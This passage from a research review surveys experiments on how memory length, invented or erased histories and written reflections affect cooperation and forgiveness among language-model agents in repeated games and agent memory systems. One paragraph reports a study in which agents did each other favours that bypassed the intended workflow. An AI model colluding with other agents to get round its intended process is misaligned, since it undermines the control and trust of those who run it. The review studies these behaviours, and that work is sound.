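None of this research shows how fast an agent should reduce the weight it gives to a past wrong. The logarithmic curve describes how students got over being hurt by people close to them. It wasn't chosen to maximize cooperation, so an agent that plays thousands of rounds a day with strangers may need a different one. In people, the feeling about a wrong can also weaken while the memory of the facts remains. A plain transcript contains only the facts, so a defection from the third round may count as much as one from the last unless the designer adds a weight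 or the model discounts old events by itself.

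## Experiments that give language-model agents longer histories

A language model keeps no memory from one request to the next. To have it play a repeated game, researchers write the past rounds into its prompt before every move, so they control how much of the record it receives. They usually don't tell the model how to use that record.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the full record of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 and the partner nothing. One partner was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after the first round. Akata and colleagues tried different wordings, labels and payoff units, and mutual cooperation occurred at most 10% of the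 time in all but two versions.

GPT-4's defections look like a grudge, but they also raised its score. The program it played against kept cooperating whatever GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 earned 10 points a round by defecting instead of 8 by cooperating. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which earns the most points against such a partner. An experiment in which the partner never retaliates therefore can't show whether an agent is punishing its partner or exploiting it.

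GPT-4 did start cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes. It had the same record as before, so the hint changed its rule rather than its memory. Some other models were more lenient without one. In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 seldom retaliated against opponents that defected less than 30% of the time, but Llama 3 exploited any opponent that did not always cooperate.

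### Up to 80 visible rounds

Ten rounds are too few to show the effects of a long memory. Liu and colleagues ran games of up to 500 rounds and let the agents see the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. They tested seven open models in four games, with three runs of each combination. Each model played only against copies of itself. In the prompt, they told the agents that there was a 99% chance of another round and asked them to maximize their total long-run payoff.

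In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 200 points each and mutual defection 100, while a lone defector got 300 and the partner nothing. With these payoffs, Molander's formula lets an agent forgive half of all defections without inviting exploitation. The other games were:

- **Public goods game:** three players each keep 1 point or put it into a pool, which grows by half before all three share it equally.
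- **Traveler's dilemma:** two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. If the claims differ, both get the lower one, plus 2 points for the player who made it and minus 2 for the other. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
- **Trust game:** mutual cooperation pays 10 points each and mutual defection 4, but one player can get 20 by defecting against a cooperator.

The table averages the cooperation rates of the seven models.

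| Game | No visible rounds | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 43% | 100% | 98% | 88% | 87% |
| Public goods game | 14% | 73% | 78% | 63% | 51% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 31% | 63% | 74% | 59% | 39% |
| Trust game | 4% | 51% | 58% | 40% | 23% |

In 20 of the 28 combinations of model and game, agents cooperated least when they saw no record of past rounds. In three of the games, average cooperation peaked when agents saw two past rounds, as it did among the students Ma and colleagues studied, and declined with longer records.

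The decline was smallest in the prisoner's dilemma, where five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round once they could see at least one past round. Mistral-7B's cooperation rate fell from 96.9% with two visible rounds to 85.3% with 80, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 92.1% to 20.6%. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's drop happened with far less than a complete log, as it cooperated 85% of the time with three visible rounds but only 36% with five.

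Longer histories lowered cooperation in 18 combinations. In 15 of these, cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points between two and 80 visible rounds, and the other three all involved Mistral-7B. Liu and colleagues call the ten combinations outside this group of 18 "memory immune", but the label fits only when about two or more rounds are visible. With no visible history, nine of the ten cooperated at most 54% of the time. Immunity depends on the game as well as the model. GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see any history, but in the trust game its cooperation rate fell from 92.7% with two visible rounds to 7.3% with 80.

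The perfect scores in the prisoner's dilemma are not evidence of forgiveness, because if neither agent ever defects, there is nothing to forgive in the 80 visible rounds. The cooperation rate depends on both how often agents start conflicts and how quickly they end them, so a lower rate does not by itself mean that agents forgive less.

Liu and colleagues explain the decline as a feedback loop. An occasional defection leads to retaliation, both stay in view for many rounds, and the model tends to continue the pattern in its history. The researchers did not need to add mistakes because the models' moves were already somewhat random. The differences between runs fit this account. With 40 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34% cooperation in the traveler's dilemma with a standard deviation of 47 points, which is about what one run near full cooperation and two near none would produce. Small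 early differences probably determined whether each run settled into cooperation or defection, so three runs give only a rough estimate of the average.

### What the agents wrote before choosing

The agents had to write out their reasoning before each move, and Liu and colleagues searched it for two contrasting sets of words. One set was forward-looking and included "future", "signal" and "forgive", while the opposite set included "risk", "betray" and "pattern". With 80 visible rounds, forward-looking words made up 50% of the matches in the immune combinations and 34% in the others.

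A second count compared cooperative words with suspicious ones. In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, cooperative words fell from 35.6 per thousand with two visible rounds to 15.3 with 80, while suspicious words fell slightly, from 14.4 to 12.9. Across the five models in this count, suspicious words rose or fell by no more than 11%, and cooperative words fell by 7% to 57%. Liu and colleagues conclude that a long history makes agents lose sight of future cooperation rather than become more suspicious.

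The word counts cannot show whether the language changed before or after cooperation broke down. An agent that has been defecting for a hundred rounds has little reason to write about cooperating, so the breakdown could have caused the change in language. Counting words also ignores their meaning, so a refusal to forgive would still add to the forward-looking total.

The agents' reasoning gives a better idea of how their rules changed. With two visible rounds, a Gemma-3-12B agent in the trust game decided to cooperate after a defection to break the pattern. With 80 visible rounds, it defected because its partner always did. In the public goods game, a GPT-OSS-20B agent with 20 visible rounds decided to contribute only after a round in which both other players had contributed. If all three players follow that rule, none of them can restart cooperation. The longer record seems to have led the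 agent to adopt a harsher rule, even though applying that rule requires only the last round. These selected examples do not show how common such rules were.

To test whether forward-looking reasoning causes cooperation, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, training it further on a small set of reasoning examples from the public goods game that were rich in forward-looking language. With 80 visible rounds, the fine-tuned model cooperated far more than the original in all four games.

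| Game | Original Mistral-7B | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% |

The model learned more than to repeat one answer, because the cooperative option was labelled A0 in the training examples but A3 in the traveler's dilemma. However, it may have learned to cooperate whatever happens, since 98% of the examples ended in cooperation. Training another copy on equally cooperative examples written in a different style would help test this explanation.

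Liu and colleagues also had agents choose without writing any reasoning. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the trust game without reasoning and in 6.9% of rounds with it. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the traveler's dilemma, the rates were 85.2% and 8.0%. These are the games in which reasoning lowered each model's cooperation the most.

The average effect of written reasoning is smaller. Across all 28 combinations, cooperation fell from 77% with two visible rounds to 50% with 80 when agents wrote out their reasoning, and from 75% to 60% when they did not. Written reasoning therefore makes the decline steeper on average but accounts for only part of it. In some cases it increased cooperation. In the public goods game with 80 visible rounds, Gemma-3-12B contributed 53% of the time with written reasoning and never without it.

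### A hundred agents that can move away

In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) placed 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash in a two-dimensional space. In each of 500 steps, every agent chose whether to cooperate with the neighbours within a certain distance and then moved a short way. Mutual cooperation was worth 1 point and mutual defection −1, while a lone defector got 2 and its partner −2. Closer neighbours counted for more. An agent with no neighbours scored zero, so it did better alone than among defectors.

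The agents remembered between zero and three of their most recent encounters with each neighbour. In the main experiment, each agent had random scores for five personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers then repeated the experiment without personalities.

| Encounters remembered per neighbour | Cooperation with personalities | Cooperation without personalities |
|---|---|---|
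| 0 | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 50.9% |

Without memory, the agents gathered in large cooperative clusters. When agents with personalities remembered one encounter, clusters kept forming and collapsing, and when they remembered three, most agents ended up alone and defecting.

The second column shows how much cooperation depended on the agents' dispositions. With one remembered encounter, the cooperation rate was 26% or 83% depending only on whether the prompt assigned personalities. Agents scoring high in agreeableness cooperated more, and those scoring high in neuroticism cooperated less. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that the agents most inclined to defect started the distrust, which memory then spread. The figures for the version without personalities are less certain because it had only three runs for each memory length, compared with ten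 for the main version.

Several features of the experiment made a longer memory especially likely to cause conflict. Half the agents started out as defectors by chance, so the first records contained many defections that no agent had chosen. The simulation also flipped 3% of all moves at random. Suppose an agent has 16 neighbours who all mean to cooperate. If it sees only their current moves, there is a 39% chance that at least one is an accidental defection. If it also sees each neighbour's three previous moves, the chance rises to 86%.

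Each agent remembered its last few encounters with each partner, however long ago they took place. A bad record therefore stayed unchanged while the two agents avoided each other, unlike in Turker and Bingol's simulations.

Hishiki and colleagues measured the tone of sentences about the past in the agents' reasoning, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average fell from 0.60 with no memory to −0.24 with three remembered encounters. A loss of cooperative language could explain the more negative tone, which would be consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that suspicious words did not become more common.

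The decline in tone was already present in the first 30 steps, when the average fell from 0.49 to −0.09. Hishiki and colleagues take this as evidence that the model reads longer memories more negatively, rather than describing a society that has already broken down. But agents with longer memories could also see more of the random early defections, so they may have been accurately describing a worse record.

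### Why having no memory gave opposite results

Cooperation was usually lowest without memory in Liu and colleagues' experiments but highest without it in Hishiki and colleagues', mainly because "zero memory" has a different meaning in each study. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an agent with zero memory saw none of its partner's past moves, so it could not reward cooperation or punish defection, and most models defected by default.

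In the second study, agents without memory still saw whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, so they could play something like tit-for-tat and move towards cooperators. Having no memory in that study is therefore closer to seeing one round in the other. On this reading, the two studies' results largely match, with agents cooperating most when they can see a partner's latest move or two and less when they see more.

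A model's default behavior still matters when it has no information, and it varies between models. In Liu and colleagues' public goods game, Mistral-7B contributed 66% of the time when shown no previous rounds, while GPT-OSS-120B never contributed.

The sizes of the declines are harder to reconcile. Remembering one encounter cut cooperation by almost 64 percentage points among Gemini agents with assigned personalities, whereas making a second round visible slightly raised average cooperation in three of Liu and colleagues' four games. The personalities probably explain much of this difference, since without them remembering one encounter cut cooperation by only 13 points.

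### How models respond to a single defection

Showing an agent more rounds changes how it plays, which in turn changes its later records. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) avoided this by inventing the record. They told each model what had happened in the previous round, asked for its next move, and repeated this 50 times for each possible outcome. The payoffs were the standard 3, 0, 5 and 1.

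| Model | Closest known strategy | Cooperated after only the partner defected | Cooperated after only the model defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Forgiver | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Win-stay lose-shift | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | Grim trigger | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Between Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift | 0% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Generous tit-for-tat | 26% | 98% |

The third column is a forgiveness rate that counts the partner's defections. It is zero for four of the five models, but some of these models still returned to cooperation after a round in which both players had defected. Claude always did so, and Gemini did so 42% of the time.

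Even so, Claude's strategy recovers slowly from accidents. If two agents use it and one defects by mistake, they take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players would. If 1% of moves go wrong, they need about 50 rounds to resume mutual cooperation, compared with 150 for tit-for-tat. The next mistake always returns them to mutual cooperation, because even if it leads to mutual defection, both then cooperate. Two agents using Llama's strategy would recover in about four rounds.

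Pal and colleagues then showed the models the previous two rounds instead of one. When both players had just cooperated, Gemini, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama always cooperated, whatever had happened before. In that situation, Claude defected if its partner had exploited it two rounds earlier, whereas it would have cooperated if it had seen only the latest round. Llama was willing to forgive a defection unless its partner had exploited it twice in a row.

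The researchers also calculated the best score any partner could get against each strategy. In a game with no end, no partner could do better than by always cooperating against any of the five one-round strategies. With two visible rounds, a partner could do better than that against Gemini and Llama, so the longer history made these two models easier to exploit.

Changing the instructions often had a larger effect. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defected almost always when told to maximize their own points, while all five models adopted strategies close to Forgiver when told to think about fair outcomes. This matters when comparing the other experiments, because Hishiki and colleagues told their agents only to maximize their payoff, whereas Liu and colleagues also stressed the long run and the partner's future reactions.

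The five models also played each other for ten rounds with the full history in view. When told that the game would last at least ten rounds, they cooperated throughout. When they knew it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round. None of these games tested forgiveness, because no model defected early enough for another to respond.

### The effect of training

Language models first learn to predict text, and post-training then teaches them to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In *Coopshift*, a follow-up to *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) asked at which stage the decline with longer histories appears. They compared three versions of each of seven small open models: one with no post-training, one trained on example answers, and one with further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played for 200 rounds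 with either two or 40 past rounds in view.

Across six two-action games, showing models 40 rounds of history lowered cooperation by an average of 1 percentage point before post-training, 8 points after training on examples and 11 after the further training. Every post-trained version cooperated less with the longer history, but five of the seven versions without post-training cooperated more. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from how developers train models. The size of the effect is uncertain because only seven model families were tested, and the 95% interval for the added decline after training on examples barely excludes zero.

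The original versions may have responded less to the game. In a three-player form of the donation game with 40 visible rounds, they cooperated 53% to 54% of the time on average, however large the benefit to others, which is similar to what almost random choices would produce. But some of them did respond to the record, and two lost 6 to 8 points when more of it was visible.

Liu, Du and colleagues also gave post-trained models saved records of earlier public goods games, then asked them for one more decision with the record either shown or hidden. When another round was likely, showing the record lowered contributions by 16 points in models trained on examples and by 22 in those with further training. All the models faced the same records, so the difference does not come from the models creating different histories.

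Showing the record also lowered average contributions by 16 and 12 points in the round that the prompt described as final. An agent that cared only about its own points would keep its money in that round, whatever the record showed. The models appear to respond to old defections even when their choices can't affect later rounds, although the size of the effect varied widely between models.

### Stronger models and tougher partners

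Most of these results come from small or older models, and cooperation changes a great deal between generations. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations of OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over those of Google's. A decline measured in one company's older model is therefore weak evidence about its newer ones.

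The available tests of stronger models mostly use short records. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 the result of one round, and sometimes of one earlier round. In a version without the earlier round, an agent could apologize and offer to take on part of its partner's losses. After one agent had defected alone, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation between copies of GPT-5.5 and between copies of Gemini, but not between copies of Claude or Mistral. Mistral apologized after its partner had exploited it, yet kept defecting even when the partner cooperated. These models therefore differed in how they repaired a conflict even with almost no history.

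One test outside these games, *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), did compare a full history with none, in agents that did each other favours in ways that bypassed the intended workflow. Full history raised the rate of favours from 71% to 87.5% for a Gemini model, lowered it from 61% to 56% for a GPT model and barely changed it for DeepSeek. With 20 runs per condition, the difference for the GPT model could be chance. Past favours are quite unlike past defections, so the Gemini result does not show that the model would forgive defections.

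Newer models can also follow very different rules depending on their instructions. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), neutral strategies from Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated with their own kind 88% to 100% of the time when no moves went wrong. Aggressive strategies from Claude and GPT-5.4 Mini almost never did so, while Gemini's did 41% of the time.

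The long-history experiments also paired agents only with copies of the same model, and none of the partners tried to exploit them. This favors very lenient agents. An agent that always cooperates scores 100% against its own copy at every history length, and the fine-tuned Mistral-7B came close to this. The same agent would lose every round against a partner that always defects. To tell whether it was forgiving or merely unable to retaliate, researchers would have to pair it both with partners that defect by accident and with partners that defect whenever they can get away with it.

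## Experiments that alter what language-model agents remember

A longer record gives an agent more text to read and usually more defections to read about. Researchers have edited agents' records to find out which of these lowers cooperation. Agents largely went back to cooperating when one group filled their histories with invented cooperation, but not when another group removed a partner's defections. However, the two experiments differ in much more than the edit, and neither tested memories that fade gradually.

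### Replacing old rounds with invented ones

Liu and colleagues ran the trust game with agents seeing 80 rounds of history, as in their main experiment, but invented most of those rounds. Before each move, an agent saw a series of invented rounds, in which both players had cooperated and earned 10 points each, followed by its latest few real rounds. The record always covered 80 rounds, so any change in behavior had to come from its content.

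The table shows how often five models cooperated. The middle column comes from the main experiment, where agents saw two real rounds and nothing else.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds only | 2 real and 78 invented rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 51.2% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 28.7% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 50.8% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 45.0% | 87.9% |
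| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 37.8% | 45.4% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the content of a long record, not just its length, lowers cooperation. The middle column shows how much of the recovery depends on false memories. Hiding 78 real rounds raises average cooperation from 11.4% to 42.7%, and replacing them with invented cooperative rounds raises it to 70.2%. Forgetting could therefore account for a little over half of the recovery, and the invented rounds for the rest.

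The effect wears off as agents see more real rounds. With ten real rounds and 70 invented ones, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 71% of the time, compared with 21% when it saw ten real rounds alone. With 40 real and 40 invented rounds, it cooperated only 12% of the time. Mistral-7B is an exception to the general pattern. With 40 real rounds, it cooperated 28.5% of the time when 40 invented rounds came first and 38.3% when none did, so the longer record itself may have reduced this model's cooperation.

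In the traveler's dilemma, Liu and colleagues also tried invented rounds that included defections. They drew these rounds from the agents' usual claims and pushed each claim to the nearest extreme, which produced a mix of full cooperation and full defection. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 42.0% of the time when it saw only two real rounds. Adding invented rounds of full cooperation left that rate almost unchanged at 41.8%, but adding the mixed rounds cut it to 3.1%. The mixed rounds had little effect on Gemma-3-12B (94.5%, compared with 99.0%).

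These experiments gave agents false good memories, whereas decay reduces the weight of old defections without adding any cooperation. Both players also saw an edited record at every move, so the edits could stop a conflict from taking hold. The experiment does not show whether two agents already in conflict would reconcile, or how an agent with 78 favorable rounds in its history would respond to a partner that kept defecting.

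### Erasing a partner's defections

In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash Preview play 20 rounds, numbered 0 to 19, against a program that always defected. At round 14, they removed the program's defections from the record without replacing them, cut the record to the last three or seven rounds, or left it unchanged.

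| Change at round 14 | Cooperation before | Cooperation after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 25.2% | 19.8% | −5.36 |
| Defections removed | 26.9% | 21.9% | −5.06 |
| Last three rounds kept | 24.9% | 20.5% | −4.37 |
| Last seven rounds kept | 25.5% | 18.4% | −7.04 |

Monoli and colleagues' table does not support their claim that erasing the evidence of defection deepened the collapse of cooperation. Removing the defections made almost no difference compared with the control. The largest fall in cooperation came from keeping seven rounds, a milder cut than keeping three.

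Much of the fall comes from including round 0 in the "before" average, rather than from round 14. In round 0, agents had not yet met a defection, and about three quarters of them cooperated. The published counts imply that cooperation averaged about 22% in rounds 1 to 13, so the later average of 20% is less than 2 points lower.

The same counts affect the forgiveness rate, which Monoli and colleagues report as 8.3% before round 14 and 7.1% after it. They describe it as a response to the partner's defections. The partner defected in every round, so a rate based on its moves would cover every round, but theirs covers only some. Their rate must therefore measure how often an agent cooperated after its own defection. If we count the partner's defections instead, the forgiveness rate equals the cooperation rate, which was about 22% before round 14 and 20% after it.

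Refusing to forgive was also the right choice in this game, because an agent earned 1 point a round by defecting against this partner and nothing by cooperating. Even if erasing the record had made an agent willing to cooperate again, the partner's next defection would have given it a reason to stop. Among control-group agents that could see the record, cooperation fell from 100% to 4% after one defection at the start of the game. If the researchers wiped the record only once, they could expect at most one cooperative round in the remaining six.

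The agents in half of the runs never saw any history, so editing the record could not affect them. These runs are a check on how much results vary by chance.

| Change at round 14 | Agents that saw the record | Agents that saw no record |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | −10.02 | −0.69 |
| Defections removed | −4.17 | −5.95 |
| Last three rounds kept | −7.04 | −1.69 |
| Last seven rounds kept | −9.23 | −4.86 |

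Among agents that saw the record, the fall was almost 6 points smaller with defections removed than in the control. But among agents with nothing to erase, the fall was 5 points larger under the same label than in the control, so the first result is weak evidence that erasure helped. Each "after" figure used to calculate this table comes from 144 moves in 24 runs, which is too few to detect effects of this size.

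### Written notes that outlast the record

Monoli and colleagues attribute the lack of recovery to what the agents had written. In half of the runs, agents wrote a reflection on the game, which went back into their prompts in later rounds. An agent might write that its partner always defected and that it had to protect itself. Removing the partner's moves left this note in place. On their account, the agent then gave its own note more weight than the edited record.

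| Change at round 14 | With reflections | Without reflections |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | −7.84 | −2.88 |
| Defections removed | −9.33 | −0.79 |
| Last three rounds kept | −5.56 | −3.17 |
| Last seven rounds kept | −10.32 | −3.77 |
| Average | −8.26 | −2.65 |

Cooperation fell further in every row when agents wrote reflections. This extra drop was already 5.0 points in the control, where the researchers erased nothing, and it averaged 5.8 points across the three edited conditions. Notes that remained after a record was erased can therefore explain at most about 1 point of the extra drop, which is well within the noise.

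The agents without reflections also cooperated less to begin with, so their cooperation could not fall as far. Those with neither a record nor reflections cooperated exactly 50% of the time, both before and after round 14. In the seven-round condition, cooperation among agents without reflections went from 29.5% to 25.7% overall, so the half that saw the record must have gone from about 9% to about 1%.

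A comparison without erasure supports the explanation better. Agents that saw no record cooperated 34.4% of the time on average before round 14. Those without reflections cooperated half the time, so those with reflections must have cooperated only about 19% of the time. The agents with reflections may have learned from their notes what the missing record would have shown them. Or reflecting itself may have made them less cooperative, as written reasoning often did in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

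The figure of exactly 50% would also result if two of the four models always cooperated by default and the other two never did. Gemini 3 Flash Preview never cooperated after round 14 in any condition, and erasing the history of a model like that returns it to defection.

A written note may be able to replace a record of past events. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tested how language models weigh evidence from a list of 64 outcomes. When the researchers hid the first 48 from later parts of the text, one small Llama model kept only about a third of the belief it had formed. Once the text stated the counts, models' answers followed the stated total. In the same way, a line such as "my partner has defected 14 times" could preserve the effect of 14 deleted rounds.

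A model's own earlier output can affect it even without a summary. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes on long tasks when they could see their earlier mistakes. Showing Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns improved its performance. An agent's own past defections might likewise encourage new ones, whatever its partner does.

Notes of this kind are common in software that gives agents a lasting memory. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes systems in which a language model writes new memories from both incoming messages and older memories. In one test, the model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleting a message does not delete the memories written from it. One widely used program, mem0, even copied the text of a deleted memory into its history table. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found the same weakness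 in tools that let users delete a memory by hand, because summaries written earlier survive.

*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tested whether agents could work out deleted items from the information that remained. Three models could often rebuild an item exactly when all its parts and the rule for combining them were still available elsewhere. They never did so when one part was missing, even though the other parts were still available. The test used artificial strings of text, so it does not show how well a vaguer judgment such as "unreliable partner" would survive deletion.

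A judgment that remains after the record behind it is forgotten may do more lasting damage than the record itself. A log entry has a date, so a designer can give it less weight as it ages. A note that a partner cannot be trusted often has no date and lists no evidence, so there is nothing specific for later good behavior to outweigh. An agent meant to forget a defection therefore also needs to track which of its notes are based on it.

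### Pairing short memories with long ones

To test what happens when only one side remembers a long conflict, Liu and colleagues paired an agent that saw two rounds with a copy of the same model that saw 80. The table gives cooperation rates in the trust game.

| Model | Both agents see 2 rounds | Mixed pair: agent that sees 2 | Mixed pair: agent that sees 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 38.0% | 17.7% |
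| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 22.3% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.1% | 32.2% | 12.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.2% | 32.3% | 4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

The agent with the short memory always cooperated more than its long-memory partner, by 10 to 28 points. In every model except Mistral-7B, though, it cooperated less than it did with another short-memory agent. An agent that sees only two rounds still sees its partner's latest defections, so a short memory gives little protection against a conflict that the partner keeps going. In the same four models, the agent with the long memory cooperated more than it did with a partner that also saw 80 rounds, by at most about 8 points.

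The trust game pays its two roles differently, so these rates do not show who gained. The public goods game is clearer, because a player who keeps the point always finishes the round 1 point ahead of one who contributes it. Liu and colleagues grouped one agent that saw two rounds with two that saw 80. The points in this table are calculated from the published contribution rates.

| Model | Contribution rate: sees 2 / sees 80 | Points per round: sees 2 / sees 80 | Points per round if all three see 2 |
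|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.9% / 58.7% | 1.27 / 1.32 | 1.32 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.7% / 5.0% | 0.86 / 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 90.7% / 89.8% | 1.44 / 1.45 | 1.41 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6% / 48.8% | 1.13 / 1.35 | 1.38 |

The agents with long memories earned more than the agent with a short one. The difference was largest for GPT-OSS-20B, whose short-memory agent earned less than the 1 point that everyone gets when nobody contributes. But the long-memory agents of both GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B earned less than they would have in a group where all three agents saw two rounds. Their longer memory gave them an advantage over their partner but lowered the group's earnings. Llama-3.3-70B contributed almost every time in every group, so memory made no difference to it.

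Liu and colleagues describe the distrust as contagious, since a single agent with a long memory can draw the others into a cycle of punishment. This fits the results for two models. With one such agent instead of none, the contribution rate fell from 47% to 28% in GPT-OSS-20B's groups and from 76% to 62% in Mistral-7B's. But in Llama-4-Scout's groups, the rate rose from 83% with no long-memory agent to 89% with one and 90% with two, then fell to 46% with three. The last figure varied by 24 points between runs, so the drop may be partly chance.

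### Why replacement worked and erasure did not

The replacement and erasure results are compatible because the agents were in very different situations. In the replacement experiment, the partner was a copy of the same model that also saw a friendly past, so it was likely to answer cooperation with cooperation. In the erasure experiment, the partner defected whatever the agent did. Liu and colleagues edited the record at every move, while Monoli and colleagues intervened after 14 rounds of conflict. Liu and colleagues also showed their agents a record of only moves and points, so it could not contain hostile notes.

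What the agents saw in place of the erased rounds also matters. Invented cooperation gives an agent evidence that it can trust its partner, whereas an empty record only returns the agent to its default behavior.

*Coopshift*, by Liu and colleagues, supports this reading. Models contributed more when the record was hidden than when it was shown. The records contained no notes by the model, and no partner could spoil the result by defecting again. Removing a record can therefore increase cooperation without any false memories, at least for one move and in models that are fairly cooperative by default.

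### The missing experiment

None of these experiments made old defections fade gradually from an agent's memory, and none compared reformed partners with exploitative ones. An experiment that did both would show whether forgetting helps agents recover from a conflict and how much it exposes them to exploitation.

A line in a transcript is either present or absent, so the researchers would need a way to make text fade. Before every move, they could permanently delete each past round with a 10% chance. Half of all rounds would then disappear within about seven moves, and the agent would see around ten rounds at a time. That allows a fair comparison with a ten-round window, because the agent reads about the same amount in both cases. Another version would keep the full log and print a weight beside each round to test whether models use such weights at all.

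The rule for strengthening memories could matter too. If each recall strengthens a memory, an agent might never forget a defection that it keeps recalling. Cairn, a reputation system presented in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026), strengthens memories only with new evidence.

The agents would also need partners that call for different responses.

| Partner | Behavior | What a good memory should lead to |
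|---|---|---|
| Error-prone | Plays tit-for-tat, but 2% of its moves go wrong | Steady cooperation |
| Repentant | Defects for 20 rounds, cooperates for five whatever happens, then plays tit-for-tat | A prompt return to cooperation |
| Falsely repentant | Apologizes after each defection and defects again | Lasting refusal |
| Constant defector | Always defects | Lasting refusal, even as old defections fade |
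| Opportunist | Defects again whenever its record has faded | Recognition of the pattern |

The repentant partner must be able to retaliate in the end, unlike the program that GPT-4 exploited in the experiment by Akata and colleagues. The falsely repentant partner is realistic, since Ufeoshi and colleagues found models whose apologies preceded further defection. In their experiment, compensation changed only the penalties that the agents saw before one last move. A longer game could deduct compensation from the partner's running score, so that faking repentance would lose the partner points.

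Researchers have already written some of the histories such an experiment needs. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) includes one partner that defected and then apologized, and another that defected and then cooperated twice to show it wanted to rebuild trust. The second description includes the partner's intention, but an exploiter could make the same two moves. The scripted records in *Coopshift* avoid this problem. In one, nobody cooperates for 20 rounds and then everybody does. In another, everybody cooperates for 20 rounds and then only the agent itself keeps cooperating. The researchers showed models the last 2, 10 or 40 rounds of each, but published only averages over all their scripts. Separate results for each script would show whether a shorter window helps reformed partners more than it helps those that stopped cooperating.

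Each partner should face agents with a full log, agents with a window and agents with a fading record. It should also face agents whose written notes stay and agents whose notes fade along with the rounds they describe. Forgetting should begin only after a conflict has set in. A control group should lose an equal number of harmless rounds, to separate the effect of forgetting defections from that of a shorter prompt. The main measures would be the forgiveness rate after the partner's defections and the points each side earns, reported separately for each partner.

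The experiment would also need far more runs than the earlier ones. If each run supplied one independent decision, detecting a rise in cooperation from 20% to 30% would take about 290 runs per condition. Monoli and colleagues did three runs for each combination of model, record and reflection setting.

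## Decay in working systems and how it can be exploited

Engineers have built fading records into software for more than twenty years, though seldom to make it forgiving. Language-model agents use them to fit the most useful memories into a limited prompt, and computer networks use them so that a machine's score reflects how it behaves now. In both cases the fading also determines how long a defection counts against a partner, and network designers have had to deal with partners that exploit it.

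### How an agent chooses what to recall

*Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated village in which ChatGPT controlled the villagers. Each villager kept a "memory stream", a complete, time-stamped list of what it had observed. Such a list soon outgrows a prompt, so the software scored every entry and showed the model only the highest-ranked ones:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the entry, so it halves in just under six game days. The model rates an event's importance from 1 to 10 when the event enters the stream. Relevance measures how close the entry's text is in meaning to the current situation. The software rescales all three scores to a range of 0 to 1 and weights them equally.

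*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based agent memories still use this scheme. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of urban travel, uses a close variant. In these systems, the agent keeps a verbatim log and applies decay when reading it.

### One betrayal in the memory stream

If a villager's business partner cheats it, the event will probably get a high importance rating, since the rating prompt gives "a break up" as an example of a 10. The rating never changes, whatever the partner does to make amends.

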